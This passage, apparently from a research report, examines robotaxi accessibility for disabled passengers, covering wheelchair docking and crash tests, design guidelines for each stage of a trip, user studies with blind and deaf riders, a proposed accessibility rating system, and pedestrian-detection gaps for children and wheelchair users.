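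Holding a wheelchair in place is much harder in a crash than in normal traffic. The American specifications allow a secured chair to move no more than two inches in ordinary driving. The voluntary crash test for wheelchair restraints simulates a 30-mile-per-hour (48 km/h) frontal impact at about 20 g, or twenty times the pull of gravity. At 20 g, a 250-pound (113 kg) wheelchair pulls on its fastenings with 5,000 pounds of force. The specifications require a securement system in smaller vehicles to withstand that load, but some power wheelchairs weigh more than 250 pounds. According to *Evaluation of Wheelchair Tiedown Loads*, from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, wheelchairs can be much heavier than vehicle seats. A seat belt has to hold the passenger as well.

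Improper belt use may be a greater danger to wheelchair users than improper wheelchair securement. Klinich and colleagues cite investigations of 69 incidents, mostly frontal crashes, that involved 74 people seated in wheelchairs. About 81 per cent were using the tiedowns properly, and only one tiedown failed, but only 29 per cent were wearing a lap and shoulder belt properly. Sixty-two per cent were seriously injured, and ten cases were fatal. Because the investigations focused on injuries, these rates do not represent a typical crash. Still, a robotaxi that secured the wheelchair without ensuring proper belt use would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

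### Docking without help

Klinich and colleagues compared the existing ways of holding a wheelchair on three points.

| System | Can the passenger use it alone? | Strong enough for a severe crash? | Works across different chairs and vehicles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four straps and a seat belt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional docking station and a seat belt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rear-facing station | Yes | No | Yes |
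| Universal docking and an automatic seat belt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Conventional docking is popular with people who drive from their wheelchairs. A fitting under the chair locks into a device on the vehicle floor. The two must line up closely, and a soft tyre or a heavy bag can misalign them. In one study, half of users needed more than one attempt. The fitting also hangs low enough to catch on thresholds. Above all, an installer matches one chair to one vehicle, so the system doesn't suit a robotaxi that picks up many different chairs.

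In a rear-facing station, the passenger backs up against a padded barrier. This works on a city bus because the bus is so heavy that its passengers feel much less of a collision, but a car doesn't give that protection. Severs suggests that a slow shuttle on its own route might manage with something simpler, but robotaxis are faster. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the Californian regulator, lists freeways and all speed limits among the conditions its cars can drive in. Even a robotaxi that never caused a crash could be hit by someone else at high speed.

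The remaining option is the Universal Docking Interface Geometry (UDIG). UMTRI's *UDIG* compares it to a trailer hitch, whose standard shape lets any heavy truck tow any trailer. The wheelchair has two upright tubes low on its back, each 22 mm thick and 75 mm long, set 222 to 333 mm apart with their lower ends 203 mm off the floor. The passenger reverses up to an anchor in the vehicle, and hooks grip the tubes. The standard fixes only the size and position of the tubes, so manufacturers can design the rest as they like. Because the tubes are behind the chair, they do not reduce its ground clearance, and because they are near the height of the passenger's centre of gravity, the chair tips forward less in a frontal crash.

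Twenty people tried a UDIG station, straps and a rear-facing station on a large bus, and 14 preferred the UDIG. Its main drawback, which participants pointed out, is that it works only with wheelchairs that have the tubes. The "yes" in the last column of the table therefore applies only if manufacturers have fitted the hardware to both the vehicle and the wheelchair.

### What the Michigan tests found

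Klinich and colleagues designed a complete system for securing wheelchairs and their users for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. It had UDIG tubes for one manual and one power wheelchair, an anchor for the vehicle, and a powered arm that brings the seat belt across the passenger. They used computer models to place the belts and airbags, asked eight wheelchair users to try the system in a stationary vehicle, and then crash-tested it on a sled with dummies.

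The eight volunteers, aged 39 to 63, took just over two minutes on average to get into position, dock and belt up. In 28 per cent of trials, they had to reposition the chair after the first attempt to dock. Around a quarter of the ratings for using the system without help were "poor" or "could be better". Two people with limited use of their hands could not work the control, though a different switch might solve that. Belt fit is a harder problem. In the layout closest to an ordinary van conversion, the lap belt sat acceptably on only three of the eight volunteers.

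In the frontal crashes, the manual wheelchair moved no more than 32 mm, against a limit of 200 mm. In the first test with the power wheelchair, two bolts sheared and the chair travelled 598 mm. After the team fitted stronger bolts and replaced much of the aluminium with steel, the chair moved 107 mm in the next test. The dummy's estimated risk of injury was still 20 per cent, the highest in the frontal series, compared with about 12 per cent in the manual chair. An airbag that adapts to the space in front of the passenger reduced the risk from 16.5 to 11.7 per cent with a realistic belt position. With the best possible belt position, the airbag made little difference.

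In the simulations, when another vehicle struck the far side of the car, no belt position kept the passenger in the wheelchair, so the team's industrial partner, ZF, designed an airbag that drops from the centre of the roof. With this airbag, the estimated risk of serious injury stayed below 2 per cent in every far-side test, although the frame of the manual wheelchair came apart in one of them.

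These results show that a passenger could dock alone and that the equipment can survive a severe crash, at least with these two wheelchairs. They probably overstate how well real passengers would be protected. A crash dummy sits upright with the belt where the engineers put it, but several volunteers slouched or leaned because of their disabilities, and the belt rode up onto the abdomen. Some also worried about having no head restraint in a rear-end crash.

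### Getting out again

A wheelchair user who docks without help must also be able to leave without help, even in an emergency. In tests by Klinich and colleagues, volunteers needed just over a minute on average to take off the belt, undock and steer out. The slowest times were 66 seconds to take off the belt and 140 seconds to steer out. These tests did not involve a crash, fire or power failure.

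If the lift on an accessible bus loses power, the driver deals with it. Federal specifications require an emergency way to lower an occupied lift, but a person has to operate it. A driverless car would need a docking hook that releases without electricity and a ramp that opens by hand or under its own weight, both within the passenger's reach. Remote staff cannot pull out a jammed ramp. Researchers improved the emergency release on an earlier UDIG station, among other features, after showing it to a group of wheelchair users. Getting out when equipment fails has been tested much less than docking.

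### Which robotaxis take an occupied wheelchair

No major American robotaxi is known to carry passengers seated in their wheelchairs without a driver aboard. Waymo's paid driverless service uses the Jaguar I-PACE, an ordinary electric car, and the newer Ojai. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes the Ojai as having a low step, a flat floor, embedded braille and a handle built into the seat, but mentions no ramp or wheelchair space. These features should help someone who walks with a stick or can move from a wheelchair to a car seat.

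Waymo provides a human driver for riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. Its help page *Accessibility features* describes these vehicles as "manually driven, not autonomous". The driver helps passengers in and out and secures them and their wheelchairs. Riders can request one of these vehicles in the app in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and through the support line in Phoenix. In Las Vegas, they have to call a local cab company themselves, according to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* page.

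Amazon's Zoox built its own vehicle from scratch, and Fitzgerald reports that the vehicle cannot accommodate wheelchairs. Tesla has announced that it is developing an accessible vehicle. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, a power-wheelchair user and campaigner in Nevada, asked Tesla when the vehicle would arrive and had received no reply by September 2026. She also told News From The States that she had found no evidence that cars from Aviari, Uber's driverless subsidiary, would take complex power wheelchairs.

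May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, joined the Michigan researchers in entering the Inclusive Design Challenge, a US Department of Transportation competition. PAVE's *Meet the Inclusive Design Challenge Semifinalists* describes their plan to install an automatic seat belt and automated docking that meets the UDIG specifications. The entry is a prototype, though, and doesn't show that a wheelchair user can now board one of the company's shuttles alone.

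Securement equipment is not much further along. Some city buses already have rear-facing stations, and drivers can buy docking systems for their own cars. In 2022, Klinich and colleagues knew of no commercial product that used the universal geometry. UMTRI has since made attachments for five commercial wheelchairs, and the lightest attachment weighs two pounds. But in October 2025, UMTRI (2025) was still asking the US Department of Transportation to fund research into independent securement, so the technology was not yet ready for operators to order.

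### The industry's reasons and the answers to them

The companies' main explanation is that they have no suitable vehicle. Fitzgerald reports that no wheelchair-accessible car currently meets Waymo's specifications. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesperson, said the company was committed to working with manufacturers, researchers and disabled people so that its driverless cars could eventually accommodate all riders, but he gave no date.

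This explanation is fair for the Jaguar, which Waymo adapted from a car already on sale. It is weaker for the Ojai, which Waymo presents as designed for driverless ride-hailing after years of work with riders and community groups. It is weaker still for Zoox's vehicle, because Zoox could have chosen any floor height and door. The Ojai and the Zoox vehicle lack an accessible model partly because of what each company decided to build.

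The battery makes wheelchair access harder but not impossible. UMTRI has installed its prototype docking anchors in a modified electric van with batteries in the floor, and Holon's shuttle shows that a low floor is possible. Securement is the industry's strongest reason, because an operator cannot buy a finished system that holds any wheelchair without help. Docking requires an anchor in the vehicle and matching tubes on the wheelchair, and neither vehicle makers nor wheelchair makers gain much by adding their part before the other does. The standards are voluntary, which Klinich and colleagues call the key barrier. A robotaxi company with a large fleet could help break this deadlock by fitting anchors and supplying riders with the two-pound wheelchair attachments.

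Companies also argue, in effect, that a human-driven van is good enough for now. Brickl replies that such rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. In August 2026 she petitioned Nevada's regulator to halt Waymo's launch, arguing that the company had no accessible alternative arranged there. "Disabled people already have civil rights," she told Fitzgerald, "we just need them enforced." Her argument does not depend on the engineering, because a company that cannot yet carry wheelchair users in a driverless car can still pay someone to drive them. Whether the law requires this, and on what terms, is a separate question.

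### One vehicle for everyone, or a few accessible ones?

Severs designed a single vehicle for all riders so that nobody would have to wait for a special model. It is a shuttle 4.8 metres long for about ten people. The wheelchair space is opposite the door, faces forwards and measures 101 by 171 cm, enough for every chair in the sample mentioned earlier. The wall behind it has UDIG hooks. When nobody needs the space, riders can use folding seats there, which spring back up when they stand. Two of these seats can face either way, so a companion can sit opposite the wheelchair user and talk. Severs added this after a wheelchair user in the workshops said he wanted to sit where he could hold a conversation.

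The design solves several problems, but it is still a concept. Severs tested it in full-size mock-ups and virtual reality, and very few wheelchair users took part in the sessions on layout. The kneeling suspension may need parts that do not exist. The shuttle also requires each passenger's wheelchair to have UDIG tubes, and Severs admits that a truly universal system would not make people modify their chairs.

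The alternative is a mixed fleet, in which most robotaxis are ordinary cars and some have a ramp and a wheelchair space. An operator could start sooner, because firms already convert minivans, and it would not send a ten-seat shuttle to collect one person. But service for wheelchair users would depend on how many accessible vehicles the company buys and where it keeps them.

Severs's case is convincing for shared shuttles, which are already large and can use folding seats so that the wheelchair space takes away few places when it is empty. For car-sized robotaxis, a mixed fleet is the more likely way to carry wheelchair users in the next few years. However, Severs sees two-seat robotaxis from Tesla and the Croatian carmaker Rimac as a sign that small vehicles with little potential for inclusion could become the norm. Until someone sells a docking system that fits the passenger's own wheelchair,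 an accessible robotaxi will need an attendant on board to fasten the straps.

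## What do design standards ask for at each stage of a trip?

Most of what a blind or deaf passenger needs from a driverless car already exists elsewhere, unlike a universal wheelchair dock. Phones read their screens aloud, lifts have braille buttons, and relay services let deaf people make telephone calls. The harder part is deciding which of these features a robotaxi must have and where in the car to put them. Several organisations have written lists of features since 2019, and a few research teams have tested individual items with disabled people.

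*Driving Toward Inclusion* (Bastola, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how passengers and drivers interact with automated cars. It covers just over 100 records, selected from more than 1,300. Its most useful finding is that almost all earlier reviews ignored personalisation. An interface that suits people with one disability can be useless to people with another, so the review recommends systems that adapt to the rider and give the same instruction in several ways. It is less useful for deciding what to build next year, because much of its evidence concerns people driving partly automated cars, and it gives a lot of space to brain implants and smart glasses, which few taxi passengers have.

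### Who wrote the documents, and who has to follow them

The Australian Department of Infrastructure published the most detailed list in August 2025. A team at La Trobe University in Melbourne wrote it, drawing on guidance from Britain, the United States and Canada and on comments from disabled people, transport operators and advocacy groups. It covers nine stages of a trip, on driverless trains and ferries as well as in robotaxis. The team included problems that have no solution yet, so that the document would not go out of date too quickly.

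The American industry's document is SAE International's J3171, *Identifying Automated Driving Systems-Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs) Passenger Issues for Persons with Disabilities* (2025). SAE first published it in 2019 and revised it in September 2025. It deals mainly with visual, cognitive and physical impairments. It is an information report, SAE's category for background material, so it identifies issues but sets no test for a vehicle to pass. It applies only to fleets that pick people up on request, not to fixed-route buses or privately owned cars. It also leaves ramps, lifts and wheelchair securement to other SAE committees, so a company could follow all of J3171 and still run a fleet that no wheelchair user can enter.

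*Automated vehicles* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, summarises the centre's report on inclusive driverless services. Drawing on two workshops with companies, EU bodies, universities and disability organisations, the centre recommends that developers apply universal design from the start and that operators offer alternatives to the smartphone app. It also urges policymakers to make accessible information and communication compulsory in these services, which implies that its advice alone will not be enough.

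None of these three documents is legally binding, although many of the Australian suggestions follow from the country's 2002 transport standards, which are. The international standards bodies add little. ISO/SAE PAS 22736, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes with SAE International, only defines the levels of automation. The British catalogue still lists the 2019 edition of SAE International's J3171 as current, and BSI does not appear to have a passenger standard of its own. Price is also a small barrier, since a German standards publisher charges 156.20 euros for the SAE International report, a lot for a local disability group that wants to check what a robotaxi company has agreed to.

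The La Trobe team struggled to get timely, full feedback from manufacturers. It tried professional networks, social media and a research organisation's website, with some success, but found the task harder than on a similar project a few years earlier. The team suspects that accessibility has become a lower priority for the companies while they concentrate on becoming commercially viable. That is plausible, but a company might also keep quiet about future vehicles or see little reason to answer questions from a market where it has no cars. Whatever the reason, the guidelines reflect what passengers need better than what manufacturers think they can build.

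The table gives one typical barrier from each stage and the feature that the Australian guidelines recommend.

| Stage | Who gets stuck, and how | Recommended feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Someone without a smartphone cannot book | Booking by telephone |
| 2. Pickup location | Someone who moves slowly fears the car will leave | A way to tell the car that the passenger is close |
| 3. Finding the car | A blind rider cannot read the code on its display | Sounds, vibration or spoken directions |
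| 4. Entering | A deaf rider misses the click of the door unlocking | A light as well as a sound |
| 5. Inside | A blind rider has no guide to an unfamiliar cabin | Tactile trail; priority seats in a consistent place |
| 6. Controls and help | Someone who cannot use a touchscreen cannot change the destination | Braille, speech or the rider's own phone |
| 7. Trip progress | A deaf rider misses a spoken change of route | Screens visible from every accessible seat |
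| 8. Leaving | A blind rider steps into a cycle lane | A warning before the rider gets out |
| 9. Final destination | Someone with a cognitive disability does not know which way to walk | Directions from the car door |

### Booking without the app

For websites and apps, the Australian guidelines point to version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium maintains. The La Trobe team recommends AAA, the highest of WCAG's three levels. Ordinary text at AAA needs a contrast of 7 to 1 against its background, compared with 4.5 to 1 at AA, the middle level. The consortium advises against requiring AAA for whole websites because some content cannot meet it. A more workable rule might be AA throughout, with AAA for screens that nobody can skip, such as booking and emergency instructions.

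People who cannot use an app need a person to talk to. The Australian document recommends booking by telephone or through a button that connects to remote staff, and the Joint Research Centre lists call centres and offline services. After booking, the rider still has to identify the car, unlock it and get help on the way, which robotaxi companies usually handle through the rider's smartphone. The La Trobe team proposes a card linked to the rider's account, like the ones passengers tap on Melbourne's trams. Because someone with limited use of their arms may be unable to reach the card reader, the team also recommends at least one other method.

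Passengers with a cognitive disability benefit most from knowing in advance what will happen. The guidelines recommend free training, with in-person sessions for people who need to practise in the vehicle, and an account that a carer can help to set up. They advise keeping adverts off screens, since they can make passengers miss a message they need. They also suggest having staff aboard while a service is new.

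An account can also store a passenger's needs so that they don't have to explain them on every trip, but this tells a company about their disability. Some people fear discrimination if they share this, so the guidelines recommend asking for consent for one trip or a limited period, rather than once for everything. Asking on every trip could make a stored profile less convenient. Letting riders choose how long their consent lasts would avoid most of the annoyance.

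Maps are another problem at this stage. A sighted passenger can see where the car will stop, while a passenger who relies on a ride-hailing app's audio hears an address or a distance. Fink, Milne and colleagues (2024) gave 12 blind and low-vision people touchscreen maps that combine sound with vibration. Users were more confident about the layout and better able to reason about it than with the audio in current apps. The study was small, but the maps need only a phone.

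### Getting to the right car

A driverless car can stop almost anywhere, but the passenger has to be able to reach it. The guidelines suggest that the booking system should take account of stairs, bins, cycle lanes and rough ground, and offer a safer place nearby if a passenger chooses a bad one. This can create a difficulty for blind riders, who may not know the new place even if it is only ten metres away. The passenger therefore needs to hear about the change early, with directions, and should be able to refuse it unless the original place is dangerous.

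Existing robotaxis show a two-character code on a coloured display, and riders can make the car honk or play a tune. Deaf riders can use the code and blind riders the sound, but neither helps deafblind riders much. The guidelines describe an experimental aid that sends short and long pulses to vibrators on each wrist or hand, with separate patterns for "arrived", "turn left", "turn right", "wait" and "stop". People with hearing or vision impairments found it helpful, but they had to memorise the patterns and couldn't use the aid to send anything back to the vehicle.

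*The Autonomous Vehicle Assistant (AVA)* describes a phone app for blind travellers that was a winner in the US Inclusive Design Challenge. Its developers surveyed 90 people and interviewed 12 before building it. They then asked ten blindfolded sighted students to find the door handle of a car about 20 feet (six metres) away. All ten failed when using GPS alone. Although everyone started from the same place, GPS put the car anywhere from 5.7 to 71.9 feet away. One student touched the car but never found the handle, because the app indicated the car was elsewhere.

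The developers then added ultra-wideband, a short-range radio signal that measures distance far more precisely. Nine of the ten students found the handle, in 49 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds for someone walking the same route without a blindfold. Several said the spoken directions came too fast. The Australian guidelines cite a 90 per cent success rate for the app, which appears to come from these nine students. Although the figure is good evidence about GPS, it is weak evidence about blind travellers, because experienced cane users have skills that blindfolded students lack, and a real street has traffic, noise and other parked cars. The developers later tried the app with six blind and low-vision people, too few to give a reliable success rate.

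An app that gives GPS directions would meet a requirement to "help the passenger find the car," but it would have failed every student in the experiment. A more useful rule would state how often blind testers must reach the correct door handle without help.

### Doors, seats and an unfamiliar cabin

A driverless car must also control when its doors open and when it leaves. The La Trobe team prefers automatic doors that slide sideways, since a door that swings outwards can hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The car should signal before a door moves and should not drive off until the passenger is ready. It could detect this through seat sensors, remote staff watching a camera, or a button the passenger presses in the app. The button seems best, because a person can be in the seat and still be looking for the seat belt. Remote staff could be the backup for passengers who cannot use the button.

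Many suggestions for the vehicle's interior are about consistency. Handrails, priority seats, screens and buttons should be in the same place in every make of vehicle, so that a blind passenger or someone with a poor memory only has to learn the layout once. A tactile trail to the seat makes sense in a twelve-seat shuttle but is unnecessary in a four-door robotaxi, though a robotaxi still needs floor space for a guide dog and somewhere to put a folded walker.

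Consistency can be compatible with Bastola and colleagues' advice to personalise everything, because each can apply to different parts of the car. The stop button's location and the alarm's meaning can be the same everywhere, while each rider chooses the volume, language and amount of speech. Companies already compete on their screens, so an outside standard would probably help most by setting an agreed position for the emergency button.

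### Talking to the car, and to someone outside it

Most driverless vehicles have a touchscreen for changing the destination. The guidelines recommend alternatives such as speech, braille on physical buttons, a socket for a braille keyboard and control from the passenger's own phone. Passengers should be able to switch off animations, and those who cannot read well should have the text read aloud or shown in sign language. When an address is spoken in a shared vehicle, everybody aboard hears it. Connecting the system to hearing aids or the passenger's phone would keep it private.

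In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) explored whether driverless vehicles could communicate more through touch. They took 16 blind and low-vision Australians, in groups of up to three, on a simulated driverless ride in an ordinary people carrier whose human driver did not speak to them. Afterwards, they gave the participants everyday objects, such as magnets, modelling clay and a heat pad, to suggest six kinds of touch signal. The participants preferred voice, which they already use every day. They found a buzz or a change of shape little help unless its meaning was clear and they could act on it.

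They also cared about how the car addressed them. Ma and colleagues conclude that it should treat passengers as competent, give them control and talk no more than necessary. The result is credible for people like the participants, whose average age was 56 and who had all lived with their impairment for some time. It does not apply to deafblind people, who may have only touch to rely on.

Speech control also fails people whose speech the software cannot understand. Bastola and colleagues report that Google's Project Euphonia, which trains a speech recogniser on one person's voice, cut the error rate for people with atypical speech from 31 to 4.6 per cent. This training requires recordings from the person first, so a robotaxi would need to get the voice model from the passenger's phone or account.

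There is much less evidence on deaf passengers, because researchers have mostly studied deaf people as pedestrians. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) tested driverless cars' pedestrian signals on 32 people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) tested similar signals on 36 people, including 11 who were deaf or hard of hearing. Nearly all of these participants wore hearing aids or implants during the tests. Neither study covers how a deaf rider would ask for help from the back seat. For that, the guidelines rely mainly on consultation and common sense.

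For remote assistance, the guidelines recommend an easy-to-find button, with the passenger's phone as an alternative, and staff trained to assist disabled people. Remote staff need not know Auslan, the Australian sign language, but should have an interpreter or translation software available. A button that opens only a voice call is no help to a deaf passenger. For people who need somebody in person, the guidelines suggest roaming teams or contracts with businesses along the route. These could help someone who has fallen, but the guidelines don't estimate what they would cost. They also don't set a time limit for answering a call or reaching the vehicle, leaving that to a service agreement that operators and others have yet to negotiate.

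The guidelines also recommend that remote staff notice when a passenger cannot call for help. According to the guidelines, current robotaxis turn on their cabin cameras and microphones only when people get in or out, or when something goes wrong, such as a passenger undoing a seat belt or touching the steering wheel. A passenger who has a seizure while belted in might not trigger either. Software could monitor the cabin throughout the trip, but the experimental system that the guidelines describe labels things such as children, pets, harmful objects and smoking items, and does not label illness. Constant monitoring would also mean filming every passenger to help a few. Letting passengers turn it on for a trip would suit someone with epilepsy who wants it, but would not help someone who falls ill for the first time.

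A crash may cut power to the doors, so the guidelines recommend manual releases and emergency plans that passengers can read in the vehicle, online or on paper sent by post. Reading the plan beforehand matters particularly for blind passengers, who cannot look for the release in an emergency.

### How much the car should say

A human driver may tell a blind passenger about a detour or explain a sudden stop. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, the study behind the advice to let users turn the sound off, tested how much of this information an autonomous car should give. Its 35 participants, 12 of them with visual impairments, watched three six-minute videos of the same simulated drive. One had only safety-related sounds, another added spoken updates about manoeuvres and the route, and the most detailed also described sights along the way and the surroundings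 on arrival.

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.10 with the fewest sounds, 3.97 with the route updates, and 3.94 with the fullest version, so the extra speech did not increase trust. Participants with visual impairments rated the fullest version as less practical than the middle one. The researchers conclude that a medium amount of information is enough, but the fullest version added sightseeing and arrival information together, which have very different uses, so the study cannot show which of them people disliked. One participant wanted to switch off "the sightseeing stuff", while a blind participant praised the description of the arrival point and asked for more details, including the car's speed and how much of the trip was left.

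A sensible default would be to announce route changes, explain unexpected stops and describe the place of arrival, with landmarks as an option. The evidence is still limited to people watching videos on their own computers, only three of whom said they were blind. Boredom, motion and real danger could change how much speech passengers want. A sighted participant also raised a concern that applies to any design, that if the car usually announces pedestrians but is late once, the passenger may worry that it has not detected them.

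Screens still matter for low-vision passengers. Bastola and colleagues cite research in which the size and type of the lettering caused less trouble than the navigation map, which was mostly unclear in ways that larger text would not have fixed.

### Getting out on the right side

A blind passenger may be most at risk just after the car stops. Fink, Brown and colleagues found that blind and low-vision travellers value information about obstacles, hazards and which side to get out on, and prefer to receive it on their own phones, mainly as sound.

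In *Light My Way*, Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining touch with sound would work better than sound alone. They built PathFinder, a panel that sits between the car seat and the window. It has five buttons, each for one section of the area outside the door, and a button rises if something is in the way there. Pressing the button plays a spoken description. A needle points towards the destination, and the car announces cyclists and pedestrians as they approach. Sixteen people with visual impairments used both the panel and a sound-only version on simulated city and rural streets.

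PathFinder took less mental effort than sound alone, scoring 7.75 on a 20-point scale compared with 11.09. Participants felt about equally safe with PathFinder in the city and the country, but with sound alone they felt less safe in the city. The two versions did not differ significantly in usability or in how well participants felt they understood their surroundings. One man said the buttons distracted him and stopped him listening. The results probably slightly overstate how well the panel works, since five of the 16 participants had earlier taken part in the workshop that shaped its design, and nobody got out of a car during the test.

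Ma and colleagues' participants preferred voice, while Meinhardt and colleagues' panel reduced effort by adding touch. These results are compatible because speech quickly conveys what is happening, and a raised button shows by touch where something is, so the listener doesn't have to remember a list. The panel also used speech for the details, so neither study supports replacing speech with vibration alone. The case for fitting a special panel in every robotaxi is still weak because many blind travellers would rather use their own phone.

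Participants took nearly two minutes on average before they felt ready to leave, 1 minute 46 seconds with the panel and 1 minute 57 seconds with sound alone. They could take as long as they liked, so these are not the shortest possible times. The Australian recommendation that the passenger, not a timer, should send the car away is important because an operator that wants its cars moving again quickly has a reason to hurry people. Operators would also have to stop where a car can legally wait that long.

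The last stage begins when the door closes. The guidelines suggest directions such as "Your destination is across the street on your left". A passenger with a cognitive disability may find one short instruction like this easier to follow than a map. The directions help only if the system has the car's location right. The AVA test showed how inaccurate phone GPS can be over a few metres, so the car should give the directions from its own, more precise position before the passenger walks off. Visually impaired people in a Californian study also wanted accurate drop-off points, according to UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute. *Accessibility of Shared Automated Vehicles for the Visually Impaired Travelers* (Wang and Yi, 2025) describes the interviews with 15 people, which explored how shared automated cars might improve their travel. Good directions would still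 not be enough for passengers who need somebody to walk them to the door, and none of the nine stages provides that without human staff.

### Scoring a car on what disabled people report

The Vehicle Accessibility Rating System proposed by Barnes and colleagues would turn such experiences into a number. It takes its categories from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, which describes what people can do instead of naming their medical conditions. The system uses three of the classification's nine groups of activities: general tasks, communication and mobility. For each, respondents rate the difficulty they have with their usual aids as either mild to moderate or severe.

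Respondents then try a feature, such as a ramp or a voice control, and rate how it changes their level of impairment when they use the vehicle, on a scale from -5 to 5. People with mild or moderate difficulty treat -1 as "no change". People with severe difficulty treat 1 as "no change", so they need a smaller improvement to reach the top of the scale. Barnes and colleagues designed it this way to stop companies building only for people who are easy to please.

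The scoring is modeled on the Net Promoter Score, a marketing measure of whether customers would recommend a product. Answers of 4 or 5 count as promoters, 2 or 3 as passives, and 1 or below as detractors. The score for an activity is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, divided by ten, so it runs from -10 to 10. A feature's score is the average across the three activities, and the car's is the average across all its features. A result based on fewer than 20 responses carries a warning.

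Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented car that has six features. They imagine 32 respondents who have difficulty with general tasks, 20 with communication and 46 with mobility.

| Feature | General tasks | Communication | Mobility | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | -4.4 | 0.0 | -6.5 | -3.6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| 4 | -4.1 | -1.0 | -8.9 | -4.7 |
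| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Whole car | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

For Feature 4, none of the 46 people with mobility difficulties are promoters and 41, or 89 per cent, are detractors, so the mobility score is (0 - 89) ÷ 10 = -8.9. Averaging it with -4.1 and -1.0 gives a feature score of -4.7. The six feature scores add up to 11.7, so their average is 1.95, which rounds to 2.0. Barnes and colleagues describe this result as a generally beneficial design.

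### Where the average goes wrong

Suppose Feature 4 is the door. Nearly everyone with a mobility impairment has rated it badly, and some of them may be unable to get in, yet the car scores 2.0 overall and averages 1.8 for mobility. Every stage of the trip has to work for the same passenger, and a good seat doesn't make up for a door they can't get through, so the lowest score is more informative than the average. Barnes and colleagues recommend publishing the scores for each activity and feature next to the overall rating, which would make the -8.9 easy to spot, but a company could still advertise the 2.0.

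The score for a single activity can also hide the fact that some people cannot use the car. For example, 40 people with mobility difficulties might rate a car with a low step and no ramp. Thirty walk with a stick and give it a 4, while ten use wheelchairs, cannot get in and give it -5. Promoters make up 75 per cent and detractors 25 per cent, so the car's entrance scores 5.0. Publishing separate scores for wheelchair users would solve this, but the system sorts people only by activity and merges those with mild and severe difficulties.

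Blind people and those with cognitive disabilities fit the categories least well. In the World Health Organization's classification, watching, listening, paying attention and making decisions belong to "learning and applying knowledge". Barnes and colleagues drop that group because people don't use vehicles mainly for learning. A blind rider's problems with a touchscreen would then have to go under communication or general tasks, alongside the problems of people with quite different needs.

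The survey counts "no change" as a detractor, just like an answer that a feature makes things worse. If deaf respondents reported that a wheelchair ramp made no difference to communication, the ramp would score -10 for that activity, which would cancel out a perfect 10 for mobility. The survey could avoid this by leaving out activities unrelated to a feature, but the sample table scores every feature on all three activities.

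Small samples add to the uncertainty. Feature 4's communication score of -1.0 is based on 20 people, including six promoters and eight detractors. By a standard calculation, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, so the true score could be anywhere from -4.6 to 2.6. Twenty responses are enough to avoid the warning but too few to tell whether the feature helps or harms. The car's overall score also depends on how the company counts features. Listing Feature 5 as three features with the same ratings would raise the overall score from 2.0 to 3.0 without any change to the car.

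One advantage of the system over the Australian guidelines and J3171 is that disabled people are asked whether a feature worked. A company can tick off "tactile controls" on a list without checking that a blind passenger can find them. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the system with users and that it would need refining before a regulator could adopt it. A useful trial would use robotaxis already in service, recruit separate groups of blind riders, deaf riders and wheelchair users, each with well over 20 people, and check whether the cars that score highly are those in which each group can finish a trip alone.

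## Do automated vehicles detect all pedestrians equally well?

Researchers have found that pedestrian-detection software misses children much more often than adults. Their results on skin tone are mixed, and they have hardly tested how well the software detects wheelchair users. Nearly all of this evidence comes from research software, because robotaxi companies do not appear to publish such results for their own cars.

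### How a detector learns

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that draws a box around each person it finds in a picture of a street and gives each box a confidence score. Engineers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn the correct boxes by hand. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's boxes are from the hand-drawn ones, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

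The training loss normally adds up the errors on every person in the pictures, so common groups shape the network more than rare ones. A network can do badly on a group that makes up 1 per cent of the people and still have a low loss. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used driving pictures with about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, and point out that the larger group could have up to 3.5 times as much influence on training.

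Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reports that all 24 of the best detectors in the study missed children more often than adults. Children are rare in pedestrian images because, as the paper notes, only 18 per cent of French people are under 15 and children are often at school during working hours. They are also smaller than adults, and they run, play and bend down more.

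Public driving datasets seldom identify wheelchair users. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that datasets such as KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset put pedestrians with and without mobility aids in the same category. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with the nuScenes dataset, whose standard test merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian" and ignores pushchairs. A developer who relies on such a test gets one score for pedestrians, which mostly reflects how well the software detects adults.

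### Miss rates and the gap between groups

The miss rate is the share of people in a scene whom the software fails to detect. A detection usually counts if the area shared by the software's box and the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The gap between two groups is the difference between their miss rates.

Suppose the test pictures show 1,000 adults and 200 children, and the detector misses 100 of the adults and 60 of the children. The miss rates are 10 per cent for adults and 30 per cent for children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The overall miss rate is 160 ÷ 1,200, or about 13 per cent, which obscures the much higher rate for children.

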